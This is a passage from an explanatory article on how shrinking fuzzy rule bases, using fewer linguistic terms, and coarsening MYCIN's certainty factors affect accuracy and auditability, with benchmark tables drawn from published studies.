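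Longer rules can overfit in the same way. Among rule bases with the same number of rules, the one with the lowest training error was not always the best on test data. Ishibuchi and Nojima think counting both rules and conditions may protect against overfitting. If they are right, statisticians as well as auditors have reason to prefer few, short rules, at least until the rule base becomes too small to describe the real pattern.

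### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer programs find small rule bases much faster. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, December 2025) presents a program that builds fuzzy rules one condition at a time, trying every available condition and choosing the one that leaves the purest mix of classes. Impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. A group that is half ill and half healthy has an impurity of 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5, and a group that is 90% ill has an impurity of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. Each case counts in proportion to how fully it meets the conditions. The program keeps adding conditions until none helps enough, and it never tests the same variable twice in one rule. With 10,000 cases this took less than 100 seconds, while an evolutionary search took more than 10,000 seconds.

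The fuzzy programs in the comparison used three terms per variable, "low", "medium" and "high". One of them was FRR, which Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, had introduced earlier that year. FRR lets the user set the maximum number of rules and conditions in advance, and it can drop conditions that don't help. These are the averages over ten data sets:

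| Program | Rules | Conditions per rule | Total conditions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary fuzzy search | 7.1 | 2.2 | 16 | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy tree learner | 10.4 | 2.3 | 24 | 76.9% |
| FRR | 13.8 | 1.9 | 27 | 81.1% |
| Ripper | 16.0 | 2.0 | 31 | 76.9% |
| CART (decision tree) | 39.8 | 5.8 | 229 | 81.8% |
| C4.5 (decision tree) | 131.9 | 8.1 | 1,069 | 83.6% |

FRR's accuracy was within 0.7 points of CART's, with less than an eighth of the conditions. C4.5 was 2.5 points more accurate than FRR but needed 40 times as many conditions, too many for anyone to read. The rule counts make the fuzzy programs look slightly simpler than they are, because several competing fuzzy rules can apply to one case, while only one path through a decision tree applies.

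The accuracy gap also varied widely between data sets. The fuzzy tree learner beat C4.5 by two to three points on wine and on credit applications, but was about 17 points behind on a set of zoo animals with seven classes and 18 points behind on skin diseases with six. This fits the glass results from 2007, since ten rules allow fewer than two per class on average when there are six or seven classes. On the diabetes data, the tree learner's accuracy was 65.10%, the same as that of a single rule that always predicts the most common class. Ishibuchi and Nojima's program had reached about 74.5% on the same data with two rules, so this failure has more to do with how the tree learner searches than with the size of its rule bases.

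Some of the loss came from badly placed terms. When the builders let the program adjust the curves before learning the rules, average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.7%. One artificial data set, on which accuracy rose from 59.9% to 83.7%, accounts for 2.4 of those 2.8 points. Accuracy also rose as the maximum number of rules went from five to 15, but it was lower at 30 than at 15.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, tested three sizes of a fuzzy tree program called FERL in August 2026, along with many other programs. The table gives average results for 30 data sets, counting each endpoint of a decision tree as a rule. The last column shows which programs are on the accuracy-complexity front:

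| Program | Rules | Test accuracy | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERL, small | 6 | 77.8% | Yes |
| SamRuLe | 15 | 70.5% | No |
| NeuRules | 19 | 79.3% | Yes |
| FIGS | 28 | 80.6% | Yes |
| FERL, medium | 43 | 79.2% | No |
| FURIA | 69 | 78.5% | No |
| FERL, large | 143 | 83.2% | Yes |
| CART | 175 | 79.8% | No |
| C4.5 | 254 | 78.2% | No |
| Fuzzy-UCS | 1,483 | 78.6% | No |

Fuzzy-UCS, with almost 1,500 rules, was less than a point more accurate than FERL with six. Most of the larger models here could be replaced by much smaller ones with no loss of accuracy. Along the Pareto front, going from 143 rules to six lowers accuracy by 5.4 points. C4.5 looks much worse here than in the December 2025 comparison, and the data sets differ, so small gaps between programs shouldn't count for much. FIGS adds up the results of several small trees, so its 28 rules are harder to read one at a time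 than you would expect from their number.

The three versions of FERL differed in more than size. The small one used fixed "low", "medium" and "high" terms, while the other two learned their own cut-off points. The fixed terms may explain some of the accuracy gap, but adjusting the small version's curves raised its accuracy by only one point on average, and the median gain across data sets was zero.

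The medium and large versions are easier to compare. On data sets that also appeared in the 2007 study, the large version was more accurate by 1.4 points for breast cancer, 1.8 for diabetes, 5.1 for wine and 8.8 for glass, so glass again benefited most from extra rules. The large version's advantage was 12.8 points on an artificial data set with two interlocking crescents, because rules whose conditions each test a single variable can follow a curve only in small steps, which takes more rules. On data from South African heart patients, however, the medium version was more accurate by 4.6 points.

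### Many short rules that add up

Another way to keep rules short is to let all of them contribute to the answer. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, November 2026) introduced FLARE, in which each rule adds points for or against each class in proportion to the rule's strength. FLARE then picks the class with the most points. Most of its rules have one condition, and the rest have at most three.

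They tested FLARE on 42 data sets and scored it by macro-F1. This measure gives each class a score that falls when the model misses members of the class or wrongly includes others, and then averages the scores. Rare classes count as much as common ones, so the figures aren't comparable with the accuracies above. The full version averages eight models of 120 rules each and scored 77.7. A single model with 33 rules and 1.4 conditions per rule scored 74.0, and one with 18 rules of one or two conditions scored 72.0. The best rival rule learner of the same gradually trained kind, RRL, scored 70.0. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that many short rules with a few longer ones do at least as well as long rules. (One sentence in their results says that long rules are needed, but the figures next to it support the conclusion.)

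Short rules are harder to audit than their length suggests when a model adds up their points. To predict whether a 27-year-old earns more than $50,000 a year, for example, FLARE adds up the points from 35 rules, although 28 of them apply only to degree 0.10 or less. No single rule decides the prediction, much as in the votes among tiny rule sets that Ordyniak and colleagues studied. Most of the accuracy also comes from the points. Even randomly chosen rules, with weights learned by a program, did better than every published learner of this kind in the comparison. An auditor who checks only whether each condition sounds sensible would therefore miss the part of the model that contributes most to its accuracy.

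Fumanal-Idocin is an author of all four of these papers, and each promotes its own method, but other groups report similar results. For systems that predict numbers, *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that 25 rules taken from a large collection of decision trees explained nearly as much of the variation as the full collection (R² within about 5%). Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, report rule sets that are both more accurate and more interpretable than those of earlier programs, and that cover over 2.5 times as many cases as the next best. If better programs can improve both at once, then poor searching caused some of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from using small rule bases.

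### Choosing one model from the front

A front may contain ten or twenty rule bases, but a hospital can use only one. Training error is no help in choosing, because it always favours the largest. Ishibuchi and Nojima recommend using held-out data to choose a size first, and only then a rule base:

1. Divide the available data into two parts, build a front from one part, and measure the error of every rule base on the other.
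2. Repeat this with several different divisions and plot the average held-out error against size.
3. Choose a size from the plot, taking both error and readability into account.
4. Build a new front from all the available data and pick the rule base closest to that size.

The builder carries over only the size because each division of the data produces different rules. Averaging over several divisions also makes the choice of size less likely to depend on one rule base that scored well by chance.

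For the sonar data, such a plot would probably point to about five rules, since two have a clearly higher error and 30 have no advantage. For diabetes, two rules would be enough unless 0.6 points matter a great deal. The choice for glass is less clear, because using seven rules instead of 28 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, and someone has to decide whether the shorter list is worth that loss.

Small differences on such a plot are often due to chance. With 208 cases and an error of 25%, the standard error is about √(0.25 × 0.75 / 208), or three percentage points. The sonar errors of 23.6% with five rules and 24.8% with 30 are therefore no evidence that five rules are better. They do suggest that the other 25 rules add little or no accuracy, and a builder can reasonably choose the smallest rule base whose error is about as low as the others'.

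To show the potential of their method, Ishibuchi and Nojima also test every rule base on the front on the final test data and report the best result. Nobody could choose that rule base in practice without already knowing the right answers. When the search counted only rules, each sonar run left about ten rule bases on the front, and the best had an average test error of 23.2%. When it counted only conditions, there were about 20, and the best had an average error of 17.3%. Each test used only about 21 cases, so some of that improvement is probably luck from having twice as many rule bases to choose from.

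The held-out error for the chosen size slightly underestimates the error on new data, because the builder picked that size partly for its low held-out error. A builder with enough data should therefore set aside a third set of data at the start, test the final rule base on it once, and give the auditor the resulting error.

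## How much accuracy is lost with fewer terms per variable?

A builder can also simplify a rule base by using fewer terms per variable, for example three grades of temperature instead of seven. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on how much the relationship between inputs and output curves. Two terms per variable are enough for a straight-line relationship, but even seven may be far too few for one with many peaks and troughs. In the largest experiment described below, going from seven terms to three lowered accuracy by about four percentage points on average. Builders can often make up for this loss by shifting the ranges of the remaining terms.

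### Straight lines between points

The simplest case is a system with one input, k triangular terms and a number in the then-part of each rule. If the input x lies between two neighbouring peaks, a and b, only the terms with those peaks have membership degrees above zero. These degrees are (b − x)/(b − a) and (x − a)/(b − a). They add up to one, so the output follows a straight line from the first rule's number to the second's, and the system's full output is k points joined by straight lines.

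Suppose each rule gives the true value at its term's peak, and the peaks are evenly spaced at a distance h. The error is then at most

h²/8 × M,

where M is the largest curvature (second derivative) of the true function, ignoring its sign. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. For x², the slope is 2x, so the curvature is 2 everywhere and the limit is h²/4. The error really does get that large, because the line between a and b lies above x² by (x − a)(b − x), which equals h²/4 halfway between the peaks.

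The table shows the largest error for x² and for one full sine wave between −1 and 1, both with inputs from 0 to 1:

| Terms | Spacing | Largest error for x² | Largest error for the sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.028 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.07 |

For x², going from three terms to five halves the spacing between them and divides the error by four. Going from five to nine divides it by four again. For the sine wave, three terms produce a flat line because they peak at the wave's start, middle and end, where it is zero. Five terms also peak at the top and bottom of the wave, which gives the output roughly the right shape.

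Choosing better outputs can reduce these errors somewhat. The lines for x² never go below the curve, so lowering every output by half the largest error halves that error, to 0.031 with three terms. For the sine wave, even the best three outputs leave an error of about 0.68.

With several inputs, the error limits for each variable add up, as long as "and" multiplies the degrees and every combination of terms has a rule. Halving the spacing between terms for every variable still divides the total limit by four, but the number of rules grows much faster than with one variable. Going from three terms to five, which halves the spacing, adds two rules with one variable and 544 with four.

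A variable whose effect is a straight line needs only two terms, because it has no curvature and so adds nothing to the error. Roubos and Babuška (2003), in *Comments on the Benchmarks*, found that a popular test problem for fuzzy systems was almost entirely of this kind. The task was to predict experts' overall rating of 105 rice samples from their scores for flavour, appearance, taste, stickiness and toughness. One published fuzzy model used 243 parameters, which is also the number of rules in a complete table with three terms for each of the five inputs. A weighted sum of four inputs was more accurate than most of the published fuzzy models, and a formula with four parameters, two of them for products of two inputs, was marginally more accurate than the best one. A table with two terms per variable could reproduce either formula exactly.

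Roubos and Babuška recommend treating a linear model as the minimum standard of accuracy. This is good advice for choosing the number of terms, because there is no benefit to using seven terms per variable if the resulting system is no more accurate than a linear model.

### Peaks, troughs and universal approximation

Fuzzy systems are known as universal approximators, meaning that for any continuous function on a limited range and any error above zero, some fuzzy system approximates the function to within that error. Tikk, Kóczy and Gedeon (2003), in *A survey on universal approximation and its limits in soft computing techniques*, point out that this requires unlimited terms. If the builder limits the number of rules, some kinds of fuzzy system lose the property altogether.

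*Sugeno controllers with a bounded number of rules are nowhere dense* (1999) gives a precise version of this result. Roughly, "nowhere dense" means that arbitrarily close to any function there are others that systems of the permitted size cannot approximate to arbitrary accuracy. For example, adding a tiny, rapid ripple to a smooth curve hardly changes it, but a system with ten rules has too few to follow a hundred ripples. The paper concludes that fuzzy systems are universal approximators only because they can have any number of rules, not because their curves can be adjusted in many ways.

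This doesn't show how large the remaining error will be. If the ripple changes a patient's urgency score by 0.01, a hospital can ignore it. Tikk and colleagues note that formulas for how quickly the error falls as terms are added require knowing something about how smooth the true function is. The h²/8 rule, for instance, requires the largest curvature, which hardly anyone knows for real patients. In practice, a builder has to try several numbers of terms and compare their errors on held-out data.

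The number of peaks and troughs does, however, set a minimum number of terms. The output of the simple system above can only change direction at the peak of a term, and the first and last terms peak at the ends of the range, so k terms allow at most k − 2 changes of direction. A full sine wave changes direction twice, so it needs at least four terms, and ten full waves need at least 22. *Optimal necessary conditions for general SISO Mamdani fuzzy systems as function approximators* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar minimum for Mamdani systems with one input: the number of points dividing the range must be at least the number of times the function changes direction.

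A function with a complicated formula doesn't always need many rules. *Necessary Conditions for Some Typical Fuzzy Systems as Universal Approximators* (1997) concludes that a few rules may be enough if the function has few peaks and troughs, but that a rapidly oscillating function needs many. *Necessary Conditions on Minimal System Configuration for General MISO Mamdani Fuzzy Systems* (2000) reaches the same conclusion for systems with several inputs.

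Some researchers have tested fuzzy systems on functions that clearly break this rule. Roubos and Babuška discuss a function of two variables,

x₁² + x₂² − cos(18x₁) − cos(18x₂),

with both variables between −1 and 1. It changes direction 11 times along each variable, so a complete table needs at least 13 terms for each, or 169 rules. Published systems with 7 to 15 rules had errors between 0.50 and 0.58 on the training data, when simply giving the average output every time would have scored 0.61. One system with nine rules had an error of 0.66 on other data. At the other extreme were systems with up to 3,000 rules, built from only 1,681 data points. Linguistic rules seem to be the wrong tool for such a function, because a reader can't learn much from 13 grades of each variable.

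### Three, five and seven terms on large data sets

Fernández, del Río and colleagues (2017), in *Fuzzy rule based classification systems for big data with MapReduce*, varied the number of terms on five large data sets. Their program splits the data into blocks so that several computers can work at once, and then builds the rules as follows:

1. It gives every variable the same number of evenly spaced triangular terms.
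2. For each training case, it picks the best-fitting term for every variable and writes a rule that assigns the case's class to that combination.
3. It gives each rule a weight, calculated as in Ishibuchi and Nojima's program.
4. It removes duplicates. If two rules have the same conditions but different classes, it keeps the one with the higher weight.
5. It combines the rules from all the blocks and resolves conflicts in the same way.

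The table shows test accuracy with 32 blocks. The last column is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class:

| Data | Cases | Variables | 3 terms | 5 terms | 7 terms | Always guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 4,856,151 | 41 | 99.92% | 99.95% | 99.96% | 79.97% |
| Poker hands | 946,799 | 10 | 58.93% | 56.87% | 59.98% | 54.26% |
| Forest cover | 495,141 | 54 | 74.62% | 83.25% | 87.44% | 57.22% |
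| Census incomes | 141,544 | 41 | 93.48% | 94.68% | 95.54% | 94.27% |
| Road accidents | 62,123 | 29 | 94.26% | 99.86% | 99.95% | 67.79% |
| Average | | | 84.24% | 86.92% | 88.57% | 70.70% |

Extra terms helped most on the forest cover data, where accuracy rose by almost 13 points between three terms and seven. Accuracy on the network data barely changed, because three terms already separated attacks from normal traffic. On the road accident data, nine terms gave 100% accuracy. Because a perfect score is unusual on real accident records, the data likely contain patterns that duplicate the outcome, such as a variable that nearly reveals whether somebody died, so this result may not generalize to other problems.

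On the census data, the system with three terms per variable was right 93.48% of the time, which is worse than assuming that nobody earns more than $50,000. It had still learned something about who the high earners were, because its AUC was 0.62, and always giving the same answer scores 0.50. With seven terms, its AUC rose to about 0.68.

Poker was the only data set on which accuracy fell when the number of terms rose from three to five. The task is to distinguish hands with one pair (two cards of the same rank) from hands with nothing. A term like "high" covers several of the 13 ranks, so the rules can't distinguish a pair of kings from a king and a queen. With seven terms, each term still covers about two ranks, which may be why seven terms helped so little. A single true-or-false variable for whether any two ranks match would solve the problem without any terms.

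These figures overstate the effect of the extra terms alone, because the program writes a rule for every combination of terms that occurs in the training data. With narrower terms, cases that used to share a rule get separate ones. For the ten poker variables, the number of possible combinations rises from 59,049 with three terms to almost ten million with five, far more than the number of hands in the data. Fernández and colleagues report training times but no rule counts. With 32 blocks, the average training time rose from 37 minutes with three terms to 139 minutes with seven, which suggests that the rule bases grew considerably. The experiment therefore can't show how much accuracy a builder would lose by using fewer terms with the same number of rules.

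Fernández and colleagues expected extra terms to matter more when the program split the data into more blocks. The results were consistent with this, but the effect was small. Going from 32 blocks to 512 lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points with three terms and by 0.3 points with seven.

The 2025 and 2026 comparisons described earlier don't separate the effect of extra terms from that of extra rules either.

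### Different numbers of terms for different variables

Variables in the same system can have different numbers of terms. In *Analysis and guidelines to obtain a good uniform fuzzy partition granularity*, Cordón, Herrera and Villar (2000) compared systems with equal and unequal numbers and developed a method to search for good combinations. A companion paper, *A Genetic Learning Process for the Scaling Factors, Granularity and Contexts* by Cordón, Herrera and colleagues (2000), gives results for predicting the cost of maintaining a town's power lines from the total length of its streets, its area, its built-up area and its energy supply. The data covered 1,059 simulated towns, with 212 kept aside for testing.

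| Terms for streets, area, built-up area, energy and cost | Spacing | Rules | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | Even | 130 | 33,506 |
| 5, 7, 7, 7, 9 | Even | 95 | 26,964 |
| 3, 3, 9, 9, 9 | Learned | 71 | 9,559 |

The errors are mean squared errors, so smaller is better. The first row shows the best result when every variable has the same number of terms, and the second shows the best when the number can vary between variables but the terms are evenly spaced. Using fewer terms for the four inputs reduced the error by a fifth and removed 35 rules. With another rule-learning method, varying the number of terms halved the error but increased the rules from 543 to 589.

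For the third row, the program also learned how to space the terms and how far to extend each variable's range, so its lower error can't be attributed to the unequal numbers of terms alone. The row reports the best of four runs with different random starting points, but the worst run's error, 18,863, was still much lower than that of either system with even spacing.

Built-up area and energy supply needed the finest distinctions. The program gave each of them nine terms, the maximum allowed, in all eight runs, four with each method of learning the rules. Total street length got between three and eight terms, and total area between three and six. Anyone who wants to use fewer terms for this problem should probably start by cutting those for total street length and total area.

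*Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* describes a simpler way to choose the number of terms for each variable. The program starts with one term per variable, so no variable has any effect. It then tries adding one term to each variable in turn, keeps the addition that reduces the error most, and repeats this up to a limit of about seven terms per variable. A variable that never gets a second term drops out of the rules. Each round produces a system, and the builder picks the most accurate one that covers enough of the cases.

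On two standard problems, this method was more accurate than the original one, which had a separate curve for every distinct value in the data:

| Problem | Method | Terms per variable | Rules | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer speed | Original | 27.8 | 39.8 | 69.8 |
| Computer speed | Fewer terms | 2.7 | 11.3 | 42.0 |
| Cars' fuel consumption | Original | 86.8 | 182.9 | 3.31 |
| Cars' fuel consumption | Fewer terms | 3.3 | 19.3 | 3.03 |

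Fewer terms improved accuracy here partly because the original method overfitted, with almost one rule for every two cars. The error excludes cases that no rule covers. This hardly affects the results in the table, where rules cover at least 99% of cases, but with only five rules the new method covered less than half of the computers.

### Fewer output values

The same researchers also reduced the number of different outputs in a system that monitors waste-water treatment. The treatment relies on bacteria that break down waste without oxygen, and it can fail if the reactor turns too acidic. An expert had rated 589 samples from a pilot plant in France, on a scale of 0 to 1, for how far the reactor had moved toward that acidic state. The program kept four of the seven inputs (acidity, fatty acids, inflow and methane) and produced 53 rules.

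Because these rules were readable, an audit could find two that looked wrong. They predicted a high risk of acid trouble when the water was not acidic. Each rested on a single sample, and the researchers removed both samples as probable measurement errors.

The remaining 51 rules still had 49 different output numbers, some of them below 0 or above 1. The researchers grouped the outputs in the data into six clusters and replaced each rule's number with the nearest cluster centre. A reader can learn six values as words, such as "very low risk", and quickly see which rules give the same answer.

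The researchers put the loss of accuracy at 15%. The error index rose from 0.046 to 0.056, or about 22%, but the first figure dates from before they removed the two samples, so the figures aren't quite comparable. Both are training errors. The researchers say that reducing the number of outputs has very little effect on test errors, which is plausible because rules with 49 carefully fitted numbers can easily overfit.

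The damage from this kind of simplification is easy to limit because the final score is a weighted average of the rules' outputs. If no output moves by more than 0.1, no score can move by more than 0.1 either. Even a change of that size may not matter for an alarm, because the predictions fell into three groups, which the researchers call very low, non-negligible and high risk. However, an alarm set at 0.2 or 0.3 would have missed a few of the faulty samples.

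### Moving terms instead of adding them

Even spacing puts more terms than necessary where the true function is almost straight and too few where it bends sharply. For the sine wave, four evenly spaced terms leave an error of 0.44. Moving the two middle terms to the top and bottom of the wave reduces the error to 0.21, the same as with five evenly spaced terms. For x², even spacing is already best because the curve bends equally everywhere.

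Suppose a hospital's score uses only temperature, and the right urgency is 10 up to 37 °C and then rises steadily to 70 at 40 °C. With terms that peak at 36, 38 and 40 °C, the system gives 20 at 37 °C, which is 10 too high. Adding terms at 37 and 39 °C would remove the error, but so would moving the peak of "raised" from 38 to 37 °C. Moving the peak keeps the system at three rules, but it makes a healthy temperature count as fully "raised", which is the problem with tuned terms described earlier.

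Cordón and colleagues' program limits how a variable's terms can move by using one number, a, to control their spacing. It rescales the variable to run from −1 to 1 and moves each point x to |x|^a, keeping its sign. With five terms, the second and fourth peaks start at −0.5 and 0.5. If a is 2, they move to −0.25 and 0.25, giving finer distinctions in the middle. If a is 0.4, they move to about −0.76 and 0.76, giving finer distinctions near the ends. The terms always stay in order, which is not guaranteed when a program moves each term separately.

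Alcalá, Alcalá-Fdez and colleagues (2006), in *Hybrid learning models to get the interpretability–accuracy trade-off in fuzzy modeling*, compared several ways to improve a system without adding terms. They used the maintenance problem and a second one, predicting the length of a village's power lines from two inputs. The table gives the number of rules and the test error:

| System | Village power lines | Town maintenance costs |
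|---|---|---|
| 5 even terms | 13 rules, 282,029 | 66 rules, 80,934 |
| 7 even terms | 24 rules, 239,962 | – |
| 5 terms, moved | 13 rules, 203,429 | 66 rules, 31,988 |
| 5 terms, reshaped | 13 rules, 251,068 | 66 rules, 23,425 |
| 5 even terms, better then-parts | 13 rules, 196,808 | 66 rules, 69,457 |
| 3 and 5 terms mixed, with rule weights | 9 rules, 156,434 | 47 rules, 22,873 |

For the villages, moving the five terms reduced the error by 28%, while increasing the number of terms to seven reduced it by only 15% and almost doubled the number of rules. For maintenance costs, moving the terms reduced the error by 60%. The resulting error of 31,988, with 66 rules, is slightly lower than the 33,506 that Cordón and colleagues report for nine evenly spaced terms and 130 rules. The two papers apply the same basic rule-learning method to the same problem, so the comparison is probably fair.

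The program reshapes a term by raising its membership degrees to a power, and it can also add "very" or "more or less" to a term in a single rule. This worked better for maintenance costs than moving the terms did, but worse for the villages. An auditor can see from the added words that a rule's condition has changed, but applying a power to the whole term does not change the rule's wording.

For the villages, the best approach with the original five terms was to keep them unchanged and choose better then-parts. The basic method picks each then-part separately, from the training case that best fits the rule. The improved method chooses them together, so that neighbouring rules produce a good average. This reduced the error by 30% without changing any word's meaning, so it makes sense to try it before moving the terms. But for maintenance costs, it helped much less than moving or reshaping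 the terms.

The last row combines broad and narrow terms in one rule base. The program uses rules based on three broad terms per variable where they fit well enough, and rules based on five narrower terms elsewhere. For the villages, this gave the smallest error in the table with the fewest rules. The reader has to learn two sets of terms and consider the rule weights, but nine rules are few enough to print alongside the terms and weights.

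Moving terms has also worked well on artificial problems. Roubos and Babuška approximated a function of two variables that changes very quickly near two corners of its range. They used a grid of seven points per variable, which people can read much like a fuzzy table with 49 rules. A program moved the points to 0, 0.03, 0.19, 0.44, 0.82, 0.97 and 1, close together near the ends. The resulting model was about twice as accurate as the best published linguistic model with the same number of rules. However, the data contained no measurement errors and covered the whole range evenly, which Roubos and Babuška say makes the task very easy.

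With real data, a program that can move every term may also fit chance patterns. On the village data, Alcalá and colleagues' most flexible method, which adjusted the terms, their shapes and the then-parts together, had a training error of 138,935 but a test error of 188,797. The mixed system with nine rules had a higher training error, 163,406, and a lower test error, 156,434. On the maintenance cost data, which had more examples, the flexible method had the lowest test error, 8,422, with 50 rules.

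## What happened when expert systems were made coarser?

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s had hundreds or thousands of handwritten rules, many with a number for how strongly the rule supported its conclusion. In MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, researchers rounded these numbers to just six values from 0 to 1. The recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten test cases. With only three values, it stayed the same in seven. This was partly because MYCIN's treatments covered several possible causes at once, so rounding might do more harm in a program that has to name one cause.

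### How MYCIN combined its rules

A group at Stanford developed MYCIN for blood infections and meningitis. Most of its rules had certainty factors, numbers from −1 to 1 that measure how strongly a rule supports or opposes its conclusion. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, quotes a rule for patients with bacterial meningitis when doctors have only circumstantial evidence of the cause. If the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule supports E. coli with a factor of 0.4, Klebsiella with 0.2 and Pseudomonas with 0.1.

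A factor of 0.4 doesn't mean a probability of 40%. As Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains, it measures how much the evidence changes the expert's belief in the conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them into

x + y − xy.

Clancey also quotes part of a rule that supports E. coli with a certainty factor of 0.75 when the patient's white blood cell count is below 2.5. If a patient on corticosteroids has a count that low, the combined factor for E. coli is 0.4 + 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.85. The second rule raises the factor by three quarters of the difference between 0.4 and 1.

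When a rule has several conditions, MYCIN multiplies the certainty of the least certain one by the rule's certainty factor. In Heckerman's example, a rule with a factor of 0.9 concludes that a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath is having a heart attack. If the chest pain has a certainty of 0.7 and the shortness of breath 0.9, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

MYCIN's builders had to change how it weighed evidence against a conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), describes how the program originally totaled the evidence for and against a conclusion and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a factor of −0.8 reduced it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored conclusions that didn't exceed 0.2, so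 one rule could cancel all the others. From about 1977, MYCIN also divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which in this example gives 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995.

### Short rules and repeated evidence

The combining formula works best when each rule brings separate evidence. In Heckerman's counterexample, someone learns from radio, television and a newspaper that a nuclear accident has killed thousands of people. If each report has a factor of 0.5, the formula gives a combined factor of 0.875, even if all three repeat the same phone interview, which should count only once.

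Splitting a rule into shorter ones can cause the same problem. MYCIN's builders encouraged experts to replace "if A or B or C, then D" with three rules of one condition each. Suppose the expert thinks D deserves a certainty factor of 0.5 whether one, two or all three conditions hold. When all three hold, the short rules combine to give 0.875. The builders noticed this flaw but never fixed it, because it never caused serious trouble in MYCIN.

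*Major Lessons from This Work* advises putting related evidence into a single rule as far as possible, which makes rules longer. In a system that adds up evidence, splitting one long rule into three short ones can exaggerate the strength of the case, though an auditor may prefer the short ones.

MYCIN's builders argued about this in 1976. Victor Yu, a physician writing the meningitis rules, used many short rules with certainty factors such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Two rules with factors of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is below MYCIN's threshold, but three combine to 0.27, which is above it. Clancey objected that nobody could reliably tell 0.05 from 0.1. He also worried that the program would add up observations that made no sense together, when a doctor would stop and ask why the patient had received a particular drug. He wanted to merge the small observations into longer rules that made sense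 by themselves. Yu replied that covering every combination would take far more rules, and that he couldn't be sure of covering them all.

Yu and Clancey both had a point. Yu's rules were short and relatively few, but nobody could judge one without knowing which others might fire with it. Clancey's rules would have been easier to judge individually, but there would have been more of them, each with more conditions.

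### Rounding the certainty factors

In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the precision of MYCIN's certainty factors mattered. They rounded every certainty factor in the rules to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. MYCIN normally divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 intervals, while the coarser scales had ten, five, four, three or two. With five intervals, the only possible values in that range were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They rounded negative factors in the same way and left the formula for combining factors unchanged.

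| Intervals | Same organisms and treatment | Different organisms, same treatment | Different organisms and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 cases | 1 case | 0 cases |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The list of suspected organisms changed in half the cases with three intervals and in nine out of ten with two. Treatment changed much less often, in no cases with five intervals and in only one with four or three.

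Coarser rounding changes which organisms the corticosteroid rule supports. With ten intervals, its factors stay at 0.4 for E. coli, 0.2 for Klebsiella and 0.1 for Pseudomonas. With three, they become 0.33, 0.33 and 0, so the rule supports E. coli and Klebsiella equally and no longer supports Pseudomonas. With two, they become 0.5, 0 and 0, so it supports only E. coli.

The jump between three intervals and two probably comes from the numbers experts liked to use. Apart from rules that were certain, the most common factors in MYCIN were 0.8 and 0.2. With three intervals, these become 0.67 and 0.33, so both strong and weak rules still count, and strong ones count for more. With two intervals, 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0, so strong evidence becomes certainty and the many weak rules have no effect.

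MYCIN's builders concluded that experts needed only four or five degrees of strength. They had chosen a continuous scale to avoid sudden jumps between categories, but the test suggests that categories would have done little harm. Categories would also make the rules easier to audit, because a specialist can reasonably object that a rule marked "strong" should be "weak", while hardly anyone can say whether it deserves 0.65 or 0.7.

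But the test covered only ten cases. Even if a coarser scale changed one treatment in five, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no change in ten cases. Clancey and Cooper also compared each result with MYCIN's own earlier advice, so the figures don't show whether the changed treatments were worse. And they changed only the numbers, keeping every rule and condition in place, though some weak rules lost their effect. The test therefore doesn't show that a builder could have made the rules shorter or asked about fewer symptoms.

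### Why the treatment rarely changed

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons for the stability. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and a rule's conditions were often fully certain, so rounding errors had little chance to build up. For most questions, only one rule reached a given conclusion, so MYCIN rarely needed the combining formula. The certainty factors determined important results in only a few places, such as the identity of the organism.

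Even there, MYCIN didn't need a precise ranking. It listed the suspected organisms in order of their certainty factors, cut the list at the largest gap and chose drugs to cover everything above the cut. A single drug often works against many bacteria, so an organism could be added to or dropped from the list without changing the prescription.

Rounding certainty factors can change the answer of a program that must name one cause. Suppose one rule supports organism A with 0.7, and two rules support organism B with 0.4 each. B's combined factor is 0.64, so the program names A. With two intervals, 0.7 and 0.4 both round to 0.5. A then has 0.5 and B has 0.75, so the program names B. MYCIN would probably have treated for both organisms before and after the rounding.

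Certainty factors can pick the wrong answer even without rounding. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives a formula for what a positive factor would mean if it depended on probability alone:

(probability after the evidence − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

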